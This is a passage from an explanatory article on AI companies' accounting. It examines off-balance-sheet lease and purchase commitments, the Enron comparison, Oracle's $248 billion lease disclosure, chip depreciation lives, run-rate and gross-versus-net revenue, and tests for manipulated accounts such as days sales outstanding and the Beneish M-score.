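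Comparisons with recorded debt are also unreliable. Yamada reports $1.35 trillion of recorded debt at the five companies, but the Fed found about $800 billion at seven, including the same five. AllMind's *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk* puts the unrecorded leases at about 113 percent of the five companies' adjusted debt, which implies debt of less than $600 billion at the end of 2025. Nikkei's higher figure probably includes other liabilities. The claim that hidden debt exceeds recorded debt therefore compares undiscounted commitments with a debt figure that depends heavily on the definition used.

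Calling these commitments "hidden" is mostly wrong. Nikkei found the figures in published financial statements and other company materials, and Yamada wrote that the accounting rules allow companies to leave them off the balance sheet. Morales (2026), in *AI tech companies have 'hidden debt' worth around $1.65 trillion, report claims*, also reports that the companies list the sums in footnotes, where small investors may miss them. Most of the total is clearly disclosed but risky.

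The Enron headline is the least accurate. The items that Nikkei described are mainly unopened data centers and undelivered equipment, which a company leaves off its balance sheet whether or not an SPV is involved, but Stanciuc wrote that the $1.65 trillion is tied up in off-balance-sheet vehicles like Enron's. Stanciuc also quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who said of such vehicles that "Enron's crime was hiding them", though more exactly Enron hid their terms. Enron had also already received the cash from its prepays, which it reported as something other than loans. The comparison would be fair if a technology company had taken delivery of its chips, or moved into its building, and still left what it owed out of its accounts.

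## Risks that are disclosed but little read

Most of the $3 trillion appears in filings that anyone can download, but if nobody reads them, shareholders may know no more than if the company had disclosed nothing. Enron's case suggests that publication is not enough, because several outsiders found serious problems in its public accounts while most of Wall Street still admired the company.

### What outsiders found in Enron's accounts

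Malcolm Gladwell's New Yorker essay *Open Secrets* (2007) describes how six Cornell business students analyzed Enron in the spring of 1998 for a term project in an advanced class on financial statements. Working from public documents, they concluded that Enron was taking far more risk than its competitors and might be manipulating its earnings. Their 23-page report advised investors to sell. The shares then traded at about $48, and the price almost doubled over the next two years.

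Jonathan Weil's *Energy Traders Cite Gains, But Some Math Is Missing* (2000), published in the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal that September, showed how readers could work out how much of an energy trader's profit had not yet arrived as cash. Enron's cash flow statement subtracted $747 million of unrealized gains for the second quarter of 2000, while its profit before interest and taxes was $609 million. Without those gains, it would have lost $138 million on the same measure. Enron confirmed the $747 million. Its chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, told Weil that the company's estimates were conservative and that its contracts lasted two years on average.

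An article led Jim Chanos to read Enron's annual and quarterly reports. Chanos (2002) told a House committee that Enron was earning about 7 percent a year before tax on its capital, which was probably less than the capital cost. His firm also read the notes about partnerships run by an Enron executive "over and over again" and could not work out how the partnerships affected Enron's finances. The firm began betting against the shares in November 2000, a year before the collapse.

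### Puzzles and mysteries

Gladwell built a general argument on these cases, using the national security expert Gregory Treverton's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. The answer to a puzzle depends on a missing fact. Gladwell's example is where Osama bin Laden was hiding, which somebody knew and had not revealed. In a mystery, such as what would happen in Iraq after Saddam Hussein fell, people have plenty of information, perhaps too much, and have to judge what it means.

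Gladwell wrote that whoever withheld the information is to blame when a puzzle goes unsolved, but that a mystery may go unsolved because readers lacked skill or effort. Prosecutors had presented Enron to the jury as a puzzle, in which investors had not been told enough. Gladwell replied that Enron was a mystery and that much of the evidence against its chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, had been public.

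The New York Times columnist Joe Nocera made the most damaging objection. In a passage that Talking Biz News (2007) reprinted, he wrote that Skilling had left out remarks about the broadband unit's troubles that staff had scripted for a conference call. Investors could not have discovered that the company was lying about that business, however closely they read the accounts.

Enron's notes also left out the most important facts. In its annual report for 2000, Enron disclosed that it traded with a partnership run by one of its senior officers. It also disclosed that it had put about $1.2 billion of assets, including rights to its own shares, into new entities that hedged its investments, and that it had recorded about $500 million of revenue from those hedges. A careful reader could have worried about a company that used its own stock to hedge its investments. But Enron didn't disclose that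 two of these entities, the Raptors, were insolvent at year-end, or how it had postponed the loss. The directors who investigated, Powers and colleagues, called such disclosures "obtuse" and concluded that they failed to convey what was really going on.

Enron was therefore partly a mystery and partly a puzzle. Anyone could have calculated that its trading profits were mostly not cash, but nobody outside could have known that the Raptors were insolvent or that Enron's gas trades with banks were loans. Gladwell's evidence is strong for the trading profits but weak for the Raptors and the gas trades, which involved the executives' clearest deceptions.

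### Should the readers take the blame?

Gladwell drew on the law professor Jonathan Macey, whose article *A Pox on Both Your Houses* (2003) argued that Enron's filings contained enough to alarm a competent reader. Macey put much of the blame on those the market relies on to read filings, including stock analysts and rating agencies. On November 8, 2001, the day Enron announced its restatement, 10 of the 15 analysts who followed it still rated the shares a buy or a strong buy.

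Many of those analysts worked for banks that wanted Enron's business, so their ratings are poor evidence of what an honest reader could have seen. Blaming them also does not help a shareholder who relied on the price. The strongest reply to Macey is that the skeptics who did read the filings could not learn enough from them. Chanos found that the company earned too little and explained too little, which justified selling the shares but did not establish fraud. Weil's sources complained that energy traders published their figures without the assumptions behind them, and the rules did not require more disclosure.

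Macey's argument applies better to AI companies because their largest promises are easier to understand. An analyst who missed Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee in its quarterly report, for example, would have little excuse.

### When a deal is too complex to disclose

Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke University, argued in *Rethinking the Disclosure Paradigm in a World of Complexity* (2004) that some structures are too complex to disclose effectively, however honest the company is. In his sample of 20 disclosure documents for special-purpose vehicles, the average length was about 40 single-spaced pages. Enron had around 3,000 such entities, so summaries of that length would have run to about 120,000 pages. The directors who investigated Enron needed about 200 pages to cover only the most significant deals, even with hindsight and excellent lawyers.

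Share prices reflect information only if enough investors understand and trade on it. When a deal is so complex that too few investors can understand it in a reasonable time, publishing the details won't correct the price. Schwarcz proposed extra protection for investors in such deals, chiefly limits on managers' conflicts of interest. Such limits would have applied to Andrew Fastow's partnerships.

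The weakness in this argument is that shareholders don't need to understand every contract, only how much the company could lose and when. Enron could have written in one sentence that it would have to report a loss of about $500 million if its own shares and the hedged investments both kept falling. It had the figure but did not publish it. Much of the complexity came from avoiding accounting rules, so it is a poor excuse for not disclosing the risk. Chanos's experience also suggests that a note skilled readers can't follow is a reason to sell.

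Schwarcz's concern could apply again to Nvidia's $500 billion financing program if dozens of vehicles borrow on different terms. Even then, shareholders would learn more from one figure for the most Nvidia could lose, and a statement of whether it bears the first losses, than from the contracts.

### How closely investors read

Few people seem to open the documents on the SEC's website. Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, studied the site's logs from 2003 to 2012, excluding requests from automated programs. The average company's annual report drew only about 28 requests on the day of filing and the day after. The count understates professional readership, because many professionals use data services. Large companies also attract far more attention than average.

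A better test is whether prices react to what is in the filings. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, compared companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with their reports from a year earlier. They measured how similar the wording was, using four methods, and sorted the companies into five groups by the result. They then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the group that had changed its wording least and betting against the group that had changed it most.

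This strategy earned roughly 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points a month more than the usual measures of risk would predict. Comparing only the sections on risk factors raised the figure to 1.88 points a month, or more than 22 percent a year. Companies that changed their wording later had lower profits and more bankruptcies. Prices did not react noticeably when the reports came out, and the losses followed over later months. Investors apparently overlooked bad news that they could have found simply by comparing two documents.

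The study measures averages across thousands of companies, and the highest return comes from one section of the reports. Investors may also have since learned of the pattern and eliminated it by trading on it. The results don't mean the market would overlook a huge number disclosed by a company as closely watched as Oracle.

Researchers have also tested whether investors treat an obligation differently when it appears only in a note. *Disclosure Versus Recognition* (Michels, 2017) compares losses from events such as fires, where the accounting depends on the date and not on management's choice. A company must record the loss if a fire destroys a factory just before the end of a quarter, but describes it in a note if the fire happens just after the quarter ends and before the company publishes its accounts. Investors reacted more strongly at first to the recorded losses, which suggests that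 they are slower to absorb information in notes.

Research on leases suggests that investors do use some notes. Under the old accounting rules, companies recorded some leases as debt and described others only in the notes. Bratten, Choudhary and Schipper (2013) estimated the debt that companies would have recorded for the leases in the notes, and compared how both kinds of lease related to the cost of borrowing and of raising money from shareholders. They found that investors treated the two similarly when the information in the notes was reliable. Lease notes are easier to use than some others because a reader can roughly estimate the liability from the amount, start date and length of the lease, which isn't possible for a guarantee with an unknown chance of payment.

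### The table that the SEC dropped

Until 2021, the table of contractual obligations that the SEC introduced after Enron gave investors some help with this work. It listed long-term debt, leases, purchase obligations and other long-term liabilities, and showed how much of each fell due within a year, in one to three years, in three to five years and later. A reader could see on one page whether a company had promised more than it was likely to earn.

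The SEC voted in November 2020 to remove the requirement for a table of contractual obligations, and companies could stop publishing it the following February. The SEC reasoned that most of the figures were already in the notes, so companies were paying to repeat them. It also reasoned that readers could extract many of the figures by computer, because companies tag the numbers in their accounts. The SEC preferred a general duty to discuss material cash requirements, which lets managers explain what matters in their own business. Some investors who commented on the proposal wanted to keep the table because it put the obligations in one place and in the same form for every company.

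The SEC's case was weakest for purchase orders, because accounting rules did not require companies to disclose all of them in the notes. Purchase orders are now the largest part of the technology companies' commitments. A standard table would not have removed the danger, but it would have settled many of the analysts' arguments about what to count. Oracle's 10-Q for November 2025 still describes purchase obligations in nearly the words of the old rule, as agreements that are "enforceable and legally binding".

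### Oracle's $248 billion sentence

That 10-Q is the best recent test of whether investors notice a large commitment disclosed in a note. Oracle published its quarterly results after the market closed on December 10, 2025, and held a call with analysts. It reported capital spending of about $12 billion for the quarter and raised its forecast for the year by $15 billion, to $50 billion. On the call, the finance chief, Doug Kehring, said that leases covered land, buildings and power, and that Oracle would not pay for them until the owners delivered finished data centers (Ford and King, 2025, *Oracle slides by most since January on mounting AI spending*). Oracle did not give the total for the leases in the press release or on the call.

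Oracle filed the 10-Q the next evening. The sixth note, on leases and other commitments, has tables of the $23.7 billion of leases Oracle had already recorded. A single sentence below them discloses another $248 billion of lease commitments, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity. These leases would begin by the 2028 financial year and run for 15 to 19 years.

The total had been just under $100 billion three months earlier. CoStar News (2025) calculated that it had risen more than 2,200 percent in two years. *Oracle's $248 Billion Rent is Next AI 'Bombshell'*, a Bloomberg column (Bryant, 2025), took the word "bombshell" from analysts at the research firm CreditSights, who had used it to describe the disclosure.

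Bryant put the average rent at $14.6 billion a year, about two-thirds of Oracle's operating cash flow over the previous 12 months. Discounted at 6 percent a year, 17 annual payments of that size would be worth about $153 billion when the leases began. That is more than the $108 billion Oracle had borrowed by the end of November, though Oracle will get the use of data centers in return for the rent.

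Share prices moved as follows, according to a shareholder complaint, *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026):

| Close of trading | What investors had learned since the previous row | Share price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 10 | | $223.01 | |
| December 11 | Weak results and the higher spending forecast | $198.85 | –11% |
| December 12 | The lease total, and a report of delays to data centers for OpenAI | $189.97 | –4.5% |
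| December 16 | Bryant's column and other coverage of the leases | $188.65 | –0.7% |
| December 17 | A report that Blue Owl would not finance a $10 billion data center for Oracle | $178.46 | –5.4% |

Oracle's largest share-price fall came before it published the lease total. Based on 2.87 billion shares, that fall cut its market value by about $69 billion, compared with about $26 billion on December 12. The leases alone can't explain the December 12 fall either, because Bloomberg reported that day that Oracle had pushed some completion dates from 2027 to 2028. Oracle denied any delay to sites it needed to meet its contracts (Roytburg, 2025, *Oracle's collapsing stock shows the AI boom is running into two hard limits*).

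Lenders had also become nervous before the filing. On December 11, insuring Oracle's debt against default cost about 1.41 percent of the insured amount per year, the most since 2009. Wealth Professional's *Oracle's race to power OpenAI puts its own credit on the line* reports that Oracle's bonds weakened further after the results. Moody's did not change its rating but warned that Oracle's liabilities would rise "much faster than the capex numbers imply".

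The reaction may have been modest because investors had already guessed much of it. Oracle had promised customers $523 billion of services and had told analysts that it rented its buildings, so it was bound to need a lot of space. Or shareholders may not have fully taken in the figure. We can't tell from the prices which explanation is right, but specialists found and reported the sentence within days, which counts against the second. The complaint about timing is more justified, because anyone who bought shares on December 11 did so without a number that Oracle published a few hours later.

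Readers had to combine two notes in the filing to see another risk. Oracle expected to earn about 75 percent of its $523 billion of contracted revenue within five years, according to the first note, but its leases run for at least 15 years, according to the sixth. If customers such as OpenAI don't renew, Oracle will still owe the rent. Oracle had, however, warned directly in its annual report that it could be "locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space".

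Oracle's lease note is clearly a case of disclosed risk. According to Kessler Topaz's *Oracle Corporation*, the shareholders who sued in Delaware rely mainly on Oracle's earlier assurances that spending would quickly produce revenue, and Oracle's final brief supporting dismissal is due on December 18, 2026.

### When courts treat a published fact as hidden

Under the buried facts doctrine, a court can treat a published fact as undisclosed if the company presented it in a way that obscured it. In Kas v. Financial General Bankshares (1986), the federal appeals court in Washington explained that the doctrine applies when a company hides the fact in a very long document, or scatters the pieces so that a reasonable shareholder would not see how they fit together.

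In Gerstle v. Gamble-Skogmo (1973), shareholders voted on a merger without being clearly told that the buyer planned to sell the company's billboard businesses afterward at a large profit. The buyer argued that the documents contained sufficient hints. The Second Circuit held that it was not enough that "overtones might have been picked up by the sensitive antennae of investment analysts". The Supreme Court took a similar view in Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg (1991), where directors had called the price in a merger "high". The Court wrote that true facts elsewhere in a document do not cure a misleading statement "if it would take a financial analyst to spot the tension" between them.

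All three cases concerned shareholders who had to vote on a merger. Someone who buys shares on the open market usually relies on the price instead. The company can then argue that professional investors had already found the fact, so the price reflected it. Lawyers call this the truth-on-the-market defense. The reasoning is that a price affected by false statements should also adjust when the truth becomes public.

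Courts set a high bar for the defense that the market already knew the truth. In Ganino v. Citizens Utilities (2000), shareholders alleged that Citizens had recorded fees in the wrong year to hide a shortfall. Citizens replied that another company's SEC filings had disclosed the fees. The Second Circuit refused to dismiss the case on that basis, because the truth must reach the market "with a degree of intensity and credibility" that offsets the misleading statement.

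Oracle's sentence would probably pass these tests. It is in the note where a reader would look for leases, it gives their amount and length in plain words, and Oracle had not told investors that its leases were small. A harder case would arise if an AI company's executives played down an obligation that readers could find only in another company's filing. Nvidia published the total of its promises to buy unsold computing capacity. If it had denied making any, CoreWeave's filing about one such promise would have been a poor defense.

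## Accounting estimates that companies choose for themselves

Oracle's lease total came from signed contracts, but other figures in a company's accounts depend on what its managers expect or which permitted method they choose. This discretion leaves room for aggressive accounting within the rules. For AI companies, the most important of these judgments are how long chips will last, what their shares in other companies are worth, and how to measure revenue.

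### How long a chip lasts

Depreciation is the part of an asset's cost that a company counts as an expense each year. Suppose a cloud company buys a server for $120 and earns $50 a year from renting it out, after electricity and other running costs. Its profit depends on how many years it expects to use the server.

| | Three-year life | Six-year life | Six-year life, but nobody wants the server after year three |
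|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation in each of the first three years | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| Profit in each of the first three years | $10 | $30 | $30 |
| What happens next | $50 profit a year for three years | $30 profit a year for three years | $60 write-off |
| Total profit | $180 | $180 | $30 |

If the server works for six years, the choice only moves profit from one year to another. If it lasts only three, the company has to take back $60 of the $90 profit it reported in those years.

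Assuming a longer useful life raises reported profit most at growing companies. If the company buys one such server every year, its depreciation in the third year is $120 with a three-year life and $60 with a six-year life. By the sixth year it is $120 with either life. The hyperscalers' spending has been rising too fast for the two figures to become equal.

All five hyperscalers lengthened the lives of their servers after 2020. Their annual reports give the following changes up to early 2025.

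| Company | Assumed life of servers | Latest change | Effect on that year's profit before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6 years | Up from 4 in July 2022 | $3.7 billion higher |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Up from 4 in January 2023 | $3.9 billion higher |
| Oracle | 6 years | Up from 5 in June 2024 | About $0.7 billion higher |
| Meta | 5½ years | Up from 5 in January 2025 | $2.9 billion higher (forecast) |
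| Amazon | 5 years for some servers, 6 for others | Down from 6 for some in January 2025 | $0.7 billion lower (forecast) |

Meta and Amazon changed their estimates in opposite directions in the same month, although both buy large numbers of AI chips. Amazon cited the faster pace of technological development, particularly in AI. A company can revise its estimate whenever the evidence changes, and it reports the current figure in the accounting policies note of its annual report.

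Michael Burry argued in a post on X in November 2025 that longer useful lives make no sense because Nvidia brings out new chips every two or three years. He called the practice of extending them "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the hyperscalers would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 through 2028, and that by 2028 Oracle's profit would be 26.9 percent too high and Meta's 20.8 percent.

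Burry's $176 billion total is now too low if he is right about how long the equipment lasts. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply that the hyperscalers will buy roughly $530 billion of computing equipment in 2026. Depreciation on that equipment would be $88 billion a year over six years, or $177 billion a year over three. The difference on the 2026 purchases alone would reach Burry's total in two years. With a five-year life instead of three, the difference would shrink to about $18 billion a year.

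How often new models come out is weak evidence of how long a chip lasts, because a company will keep running an old chip while the rent exceeds the running costs. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, uses roughly 12 cents of electricity an hour, including its share of the server and cooling, so it is worth running even at a rent of $1 an hour. The argument for a shorter life is stronger where electricity is scarce, because an old chip then takes power that a newer one could use to do far more work.

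Falling rental prices partly supported Burry's argument. Renting an H100 cost around $8 an hour at the height of the 2023 shortage and often little more than $2 by late 2024. In March 2025 Jensen Huang joked that once Nvidia's next chips shipped in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the H100's generation of chips. Amazon cut its rental prices for several kinds of Nvidia chip by up to 45 percent that June.

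Older chips have stayed in use, however. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said in November 2025 that customers had booked all its A100 chips, which date from 2020, and that it had re-rented a batch of H100s at 95 percent of the original price. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said that Google's own seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were in full use. Nvidia made the same point in a memo to analysts that month. All three companies benefit if people believe that chips last. Full use is also weak evidence about price, since a chip can be busy at a quarter of its original rent.

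Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 and said that it cost significantly more than similar computing under multiyear contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A shortage that raises short-term prices also keeps old chips valuable, so the useful lives that companies assume for their chips have not yet been tested in a slump, when rents for the oldest chips would probably fall first.

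Companies publish how long they assume their equipment will last, its original cost and the effect of any change in the assumption, so readers can recalculate depreciation using a different life. For $100 billion of servers, assuming four years instead of six raises annual depreciation from $16.7 billion to $25 billion. The recalculation is only approximate, because the companies do not separate AI chips from ordinary servers and the cost may include machines they have already fully depreciated. Free cash flow does not depend on the assumed life, because the company subtracts the full price when it pays.

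Accounting rules provide only a weak check on these estimates. GAAP requires a write-down when the undiscounted cash a company expects from a group of assets falls below their recorded value. A group can be an entire data center or more, so a chip can lose half its market price without triggering a write-down.

Companies publish their estimates of how long equipment will last, and auditors and readers can test them, so Burry's charge of fraud does not fit. The longest estimates are aggressive but permitted, particularly at companies that buy mostly AI chips. WorldCom, by contrast, recorded running costs as assets, though that spending had bought no equipment.

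Depreciation can still be used to commit fraud. In 2002 the SEC sued the founder of Waste Management and five other former executives, alleging that they had inflated profit by $1.7 billion, partly by extending the assumed lives of garbage trucks and using unsupported resale values. Comparable evidence at an AI company would be an internal plan to scrap chips after three years while the accounts assumed six, or signs that managers had chosen a chip life to meet a profit target.

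### Profit from other companies' share prices

Since 2018, GAAP has required companies to include most changes in the value of their shareholdings in profit, even if they haven't sold any shares. For listed shares, they use the market price. For shares in private companies, they may keep the original cost until somebody buys similar shares. They must then use the new price. Companies that own shares in AI labs therefore record gains in jumps, when the labs raise money.

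Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was valued at about $74 billion in an April 2026 filing, based on a February price that put Anthropic's value at $380 billion. Anthropic's valuation later reached $965 billion. In the next quarter, Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic preferred stock by another $50.5 billion, according to the filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that in one of those two quarters, Amazon made more from Anthropic's rising value than from its advertising business. Amazon received no cash from the increase.

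The same rise in value can appear as a loss at the lab. Suppose a lab borrows $10 on a note that the lender can exchange for shares. If those shares become worth $25, the lender gains $15, and the lab may have to record a $15 charge because it now owes something worth $25. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing such notes and similar instruments. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes the investor's gain as the issuer's charge. The two amounts can differ because a company doesn't normally revalue its own ordinary or preferred shares.

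Nvidia publishes a second profit figure that leaves out gains on its stakes and some smaller items, such as acquisition costs. The table combines the August results from Nvidia (2026) with those it published in November.

| Quarter ending | Earnings per share under GAAP | Without gains on stakes and some other items | Difference as a share of the GAAP figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 26, 2026 | $2.39 | $1.87 | 22% |
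| July 26, 2026 | $2.46 | $2.22 | 10% |
| October 25, 2026 | $2.70 | $2.68 | 1% |

The gains raised Nvidia's reported profit but slowed its reported growth. From April to July, earnings per share grew 3 percent under GAAP and 19 percent on the second measure, because the gains were twice as large in the earlier quarter. Managers who wanted to use the gains to show steady growth would have spread them differently.

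A reader can check the second figure against Nvidia's tables. For the July quarter, the adjustments remove $7.3 billion of pre-tax profit and $1.5 billion of related tax, which lowers profit from $59.7 billion to $54.0 billion, or $2.22 for each of 24.3 billion shares. Gains on stakes were $7.8 billion that quarter, so they account for nearly all of the difference.

Older versions of the second figure are not comparable with newer ones. For the financial year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia reported $4.77 per share on this basis and $4.90 under GAAP, but the $4.77 left out the cost of paying employees in shares. Nvidia began including that cost the following quarter, which lowers the figure, and restated earlier periods to match.

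Readers can't check the private valuations behind gains on startup shares. Suppose Nvidia buys shares in a startup for $10 and later joins a new funding round at twice the price. Its old shares are then valued at $20, and it reports a $10 gain that depends partly on a price Nvidia itself agreed to pay. Reporting that gain would be fraud if Nvidia had secretly promised to protect the other investors from losses so that they would accept the higher price. There is no public evidence that it did.

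Guarantees are even harder to value because they have no share price. *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia's SEC probe* (Estrada, 2026) cites reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, raised concerns internally in spring 2026 about loans that Nvidia was backing for AI startups, questioning how it chose the borrowers and valued the guarantees. An objection like this can be a sign of healthy controls, but it could also help prove knowledge or recklessness if the company later published values that its finance chief thought were wrong. The reports do not establish which values Nvidia used afterward.

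### Annualized revenue

AI labs often announce "run-rate" or annualized revenue, which converts a recent month's sales into a yearly figure. GAAP does not define this figure, and auditors do not audit it. In May 2026, Anthropic calculated its run-rate by adding 13 times its last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage and 12 times its monthly subscription revenue, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted in Willison (2026).

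If a lab makes $100 from usage in 28 days and $20 a month from subscriptions, its run rate is 13 times $100 plus 12 times $20, or $1,540. If half of that usage revenue came from one customer's project that has now finished, the project adds $650 to the run rate, although it brought in only $50.

Readers can use the filings for Anthropic's planned stock market listing to compare its run rate with its recorded revenue. Its run rate was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

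| Measure of Anthropic's revenue | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recorded in 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| Recorded in the 12 months to September 2026 | About $35 billion |
| Recorded in July to September 2026, multiplied by four | About $68 billion |
| Run rate on October 31, 2026 | About $81 billion |

All four can be correct because sales were growing fast. The $81 billion run rate is 2.3 times the revenue Anthropic recorded over the previous year, so a headline that calls it "annual revenue" is wrong.

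Earlier run rates underestimated later revenue. Willison reports a run rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic recorded $33.2 billion in revenue over the next nine months. When growth changes quickly, a run rate can be too high or too low as a forecast. Recorded revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and by $5.4 billion in the third. In *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, Ehsan (2026) points to a warning in the filing that growth may slow sharply.

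Readers can make these calculations only for a company that publishes its accounts. OpenAI had filed its listing documents confidentially by June, and investors now expect it to sell shares in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Until the documents are public, outsiders cannot compare its announced revenue with audited figures. An honest run rate with a stated formula is a disclosed estimate. It becomes a false statement if the company counts sales it has not made, such as free trials, or changes the formula after a bad month without saying so.

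### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI also account differently for some sales made through cloud companies. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a lab's model through a cloud company, which keeps $25, and the lab has $40 of other costs.

| | Lab reports the gross amount | Lab reports the net amount |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $75 |
| Cloud company's share, recorded as a cost | $25 | – |
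| Other costs | $40 | $40 |
| Profit | $35 | $35 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 35% | 47% |

GAAP requires the lab to report the gross amount if it is the principal, meaning it controls the service before the customer receives it, and the net amount if it is an agent arranging the cloud company's sale. Accountants consider factors such as who is responsible for delivering the service and who sets the price. These factors can support different answers when the model belongs to the lab and the customer account belongs to the cloud company.

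Anthropic regards itself as the principal in sales through partners and reports the full amount as revenue, while OpenAI reports only the part it keeps from some partner sales, as the accounting professor Francine McKenna explained in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The contracts may differ enough to justify both treatments, but comparing the two companies' reported revenue still exaggerates Anthropic's size relative to OpenAI's.

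Anthropic's listing documents confirm that it reports cloud marketplace sales gross, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) object that more than 40 percent of its revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it doesn't disclose how much it earns through each or pays to each. They want the SEC to ask for this information before the shares go on sale.

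A reader can estimate how far net revenue falls below gross by multiplying the marketplace share of revenue by the cloud companies' cut. If 40 percent of sales go through marketplaces and the cut is 25 percent, net revenue is 10 percent lower than gross. That would reduce Anthropic's $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026 to about $15.3 billion. If the cut were 10 percent instead, the figure would be about $16.3 billion.

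Internet companies had the same dispute over whether to report revenue gross or net. In the third quarter of 1999 the travel site Priceline reported $152 million of revenue, of which it passed $134 million to airlines, hotels and other suppliers. In 2011 Groupon, which sold discount vouchers for local businesses, switched from gross to net while preparing to list its shares, and its 2010 revenue fell from $713 million to $313 million. Its losses did not change. The choice can therefore have a large effect on reported revenue without any allegation of fraud. An AI lab's choice would become fraudulent if the lab hid contract terms from its auditor because they showed that the cloud company was really the seller.

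### Backlog that depends on one customer

Backlog is the amount customers have agreed to pay for services they have not yet received. It reassures lenders and shareholders that somebody will use the data centers, but only if the customers can pay.

Microsoft reported a $625 billion backlog of contracts with business customers at the end of 2025 and said that about 45 percent came from OpenAI. A reader who doubts that OpenAI will meet its commitments can subtract roughly $280 billion. Oracle's backlog was $523 billion a month earlier. The Wall Street Journal had reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, which would be more than half of that total. GAAP requires companies to disclose when one customer supplies at least 10 percent of recorded revenue, but has no such rule for backlog.

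A contract can enter the backlog even if the customer could not pay for all of it today. When the seller judges whether it will probably collect payment, it can consider its ability to stop service if the customer stops paying. Stopping service protects the seller from years of unpaid bills but leaves it with a data center it built or leased for the customer.

Anthropic's commitments show how much its suppliers' backlogs depend on its future growth. In November 2026 it had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, of which it expects $451.6 billion to fall due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. That averages more than $100 billion a year, compared with its $81 billion revenue run rate. It had $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments in June, so it can cover a shortfall for some time, but the later payments depend on revenue it has not yet earned.

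How easily the customer can leave matters just as much. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX allow termination on 90 days' notice. If a customer can leave on those terms without a large penalty, only about 90 days of future revenue belongs in the seller's backlog, however long the parties expect the arrangement to last. A seller that counted ten years, or that secretly gave its customer a right to cancel, would be misleading investors much as Qwest's salespeople did when they hid promises from the company's accountants.

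## Tests for manipulated accounts, and what they say about Nvidia

Companies can argue about how long a chip will last, but some have reported sales or profits that never existed. These false figures have to appear somewhere in the accounts, so analysts have developed tests that look for them in published numbers. In November 2025 a post on the newsletter site Substack claimed that an algorithm had used published numbers to uncover a $610 billion fraud centered on Nvidia.

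### Receivables, inventory and cash

No customer pays for an invented sale, so the false revenue stays on the balance sheet as a receivable. Analysts therefore watch for receivables that grow faster than sales. The usual measure is days sales outstanding (DSO), which estimates how long customers take to pay:

DSO = receivables ÷ revenue × days in the period

Suppose a firm makes $90 of real sales every 90 days, and customers pay after 30 days. At the end of each quarter they owe $30, so days sales outstanding (DSO) is 30 days. The firm then starts to invent $10 of sales a quarter. Revenue rises to $100 and stays there, but receivables rise to $40, $50 and then $60 because nobody pays the false bills. DSO rises to 36, 45 and then 54 days.

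DSO can also rise at an honest company, for example because it offers longer payment terms or ships more goods late in the quarter. If it sells $100 of goods in each of the first two months and $200 in the third, and everyone pays in 30 days, customers owe $200 at the end of the quarter on $400 of revenue. DSO is then 45 days, although nobody has paid late.

Rising inventory is a second sign. Unsold goods pile up when demand weakens, and a company can also hide costs in inventory. If it sells goods that cost $60 to make but records only $50 as the cost, the other $10 stays in inventory and profit is $10 too high. But companies also build up inventory before they launch a new product.

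Profit without matching operating cash flow is the most general sign of manipulated accounts, because an invented sale raises profit but brings in no cash. But this test can miss companies such as Enron and WorldCom, which inflated their operating cash flow too.

### The Beneish M-score

The accounting professor Messod Beneish combined these signs and several others into one number, the M-score, which uses eight ratios. He derived it in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (1999) by comparing companies known to have manipulated their earnings with other companies in the same industries.

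| Ratio | How to calculate it | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Days' sales in receivables (DSRI) | Receivables ÷ sales, this year ÷ last year | 0.920 |
| Gross margin (GMI) | Last year's gross margin ÷ this year's | 0.528 |
| Asset quality (AQI) | Share of assets other than current assets and property, this year ÷ last year | 0.404 |
| Sales growth (SGI) | This year's sales ÷ last year's | 0.892 |
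| Depreciation (DEPI) | Last year's depreciation rate ÷ this year's | 0.115 |
| Overhead (SGAI) | Selling and administrative costs ÷ sales, this year ÷ last year | –0.172 |
| Leverage (LVGI) | Current liabilities plus long-term debt, as a share of assets, this year ÷ last year | –0.327 |
| Accruals (TATA) | (Profit – operating cash flow) ÷ total assets | 4.679 |

Gross margin is the share of sales left after the cost of making the goods. Current assets are cash and things a company expects to turn into cash within a year. The depreciation rate is depreciation divided by the sum of depreciation and the recorded value of property. The formula is:

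M = (each ratio × its coefficient, added together) – 4.84

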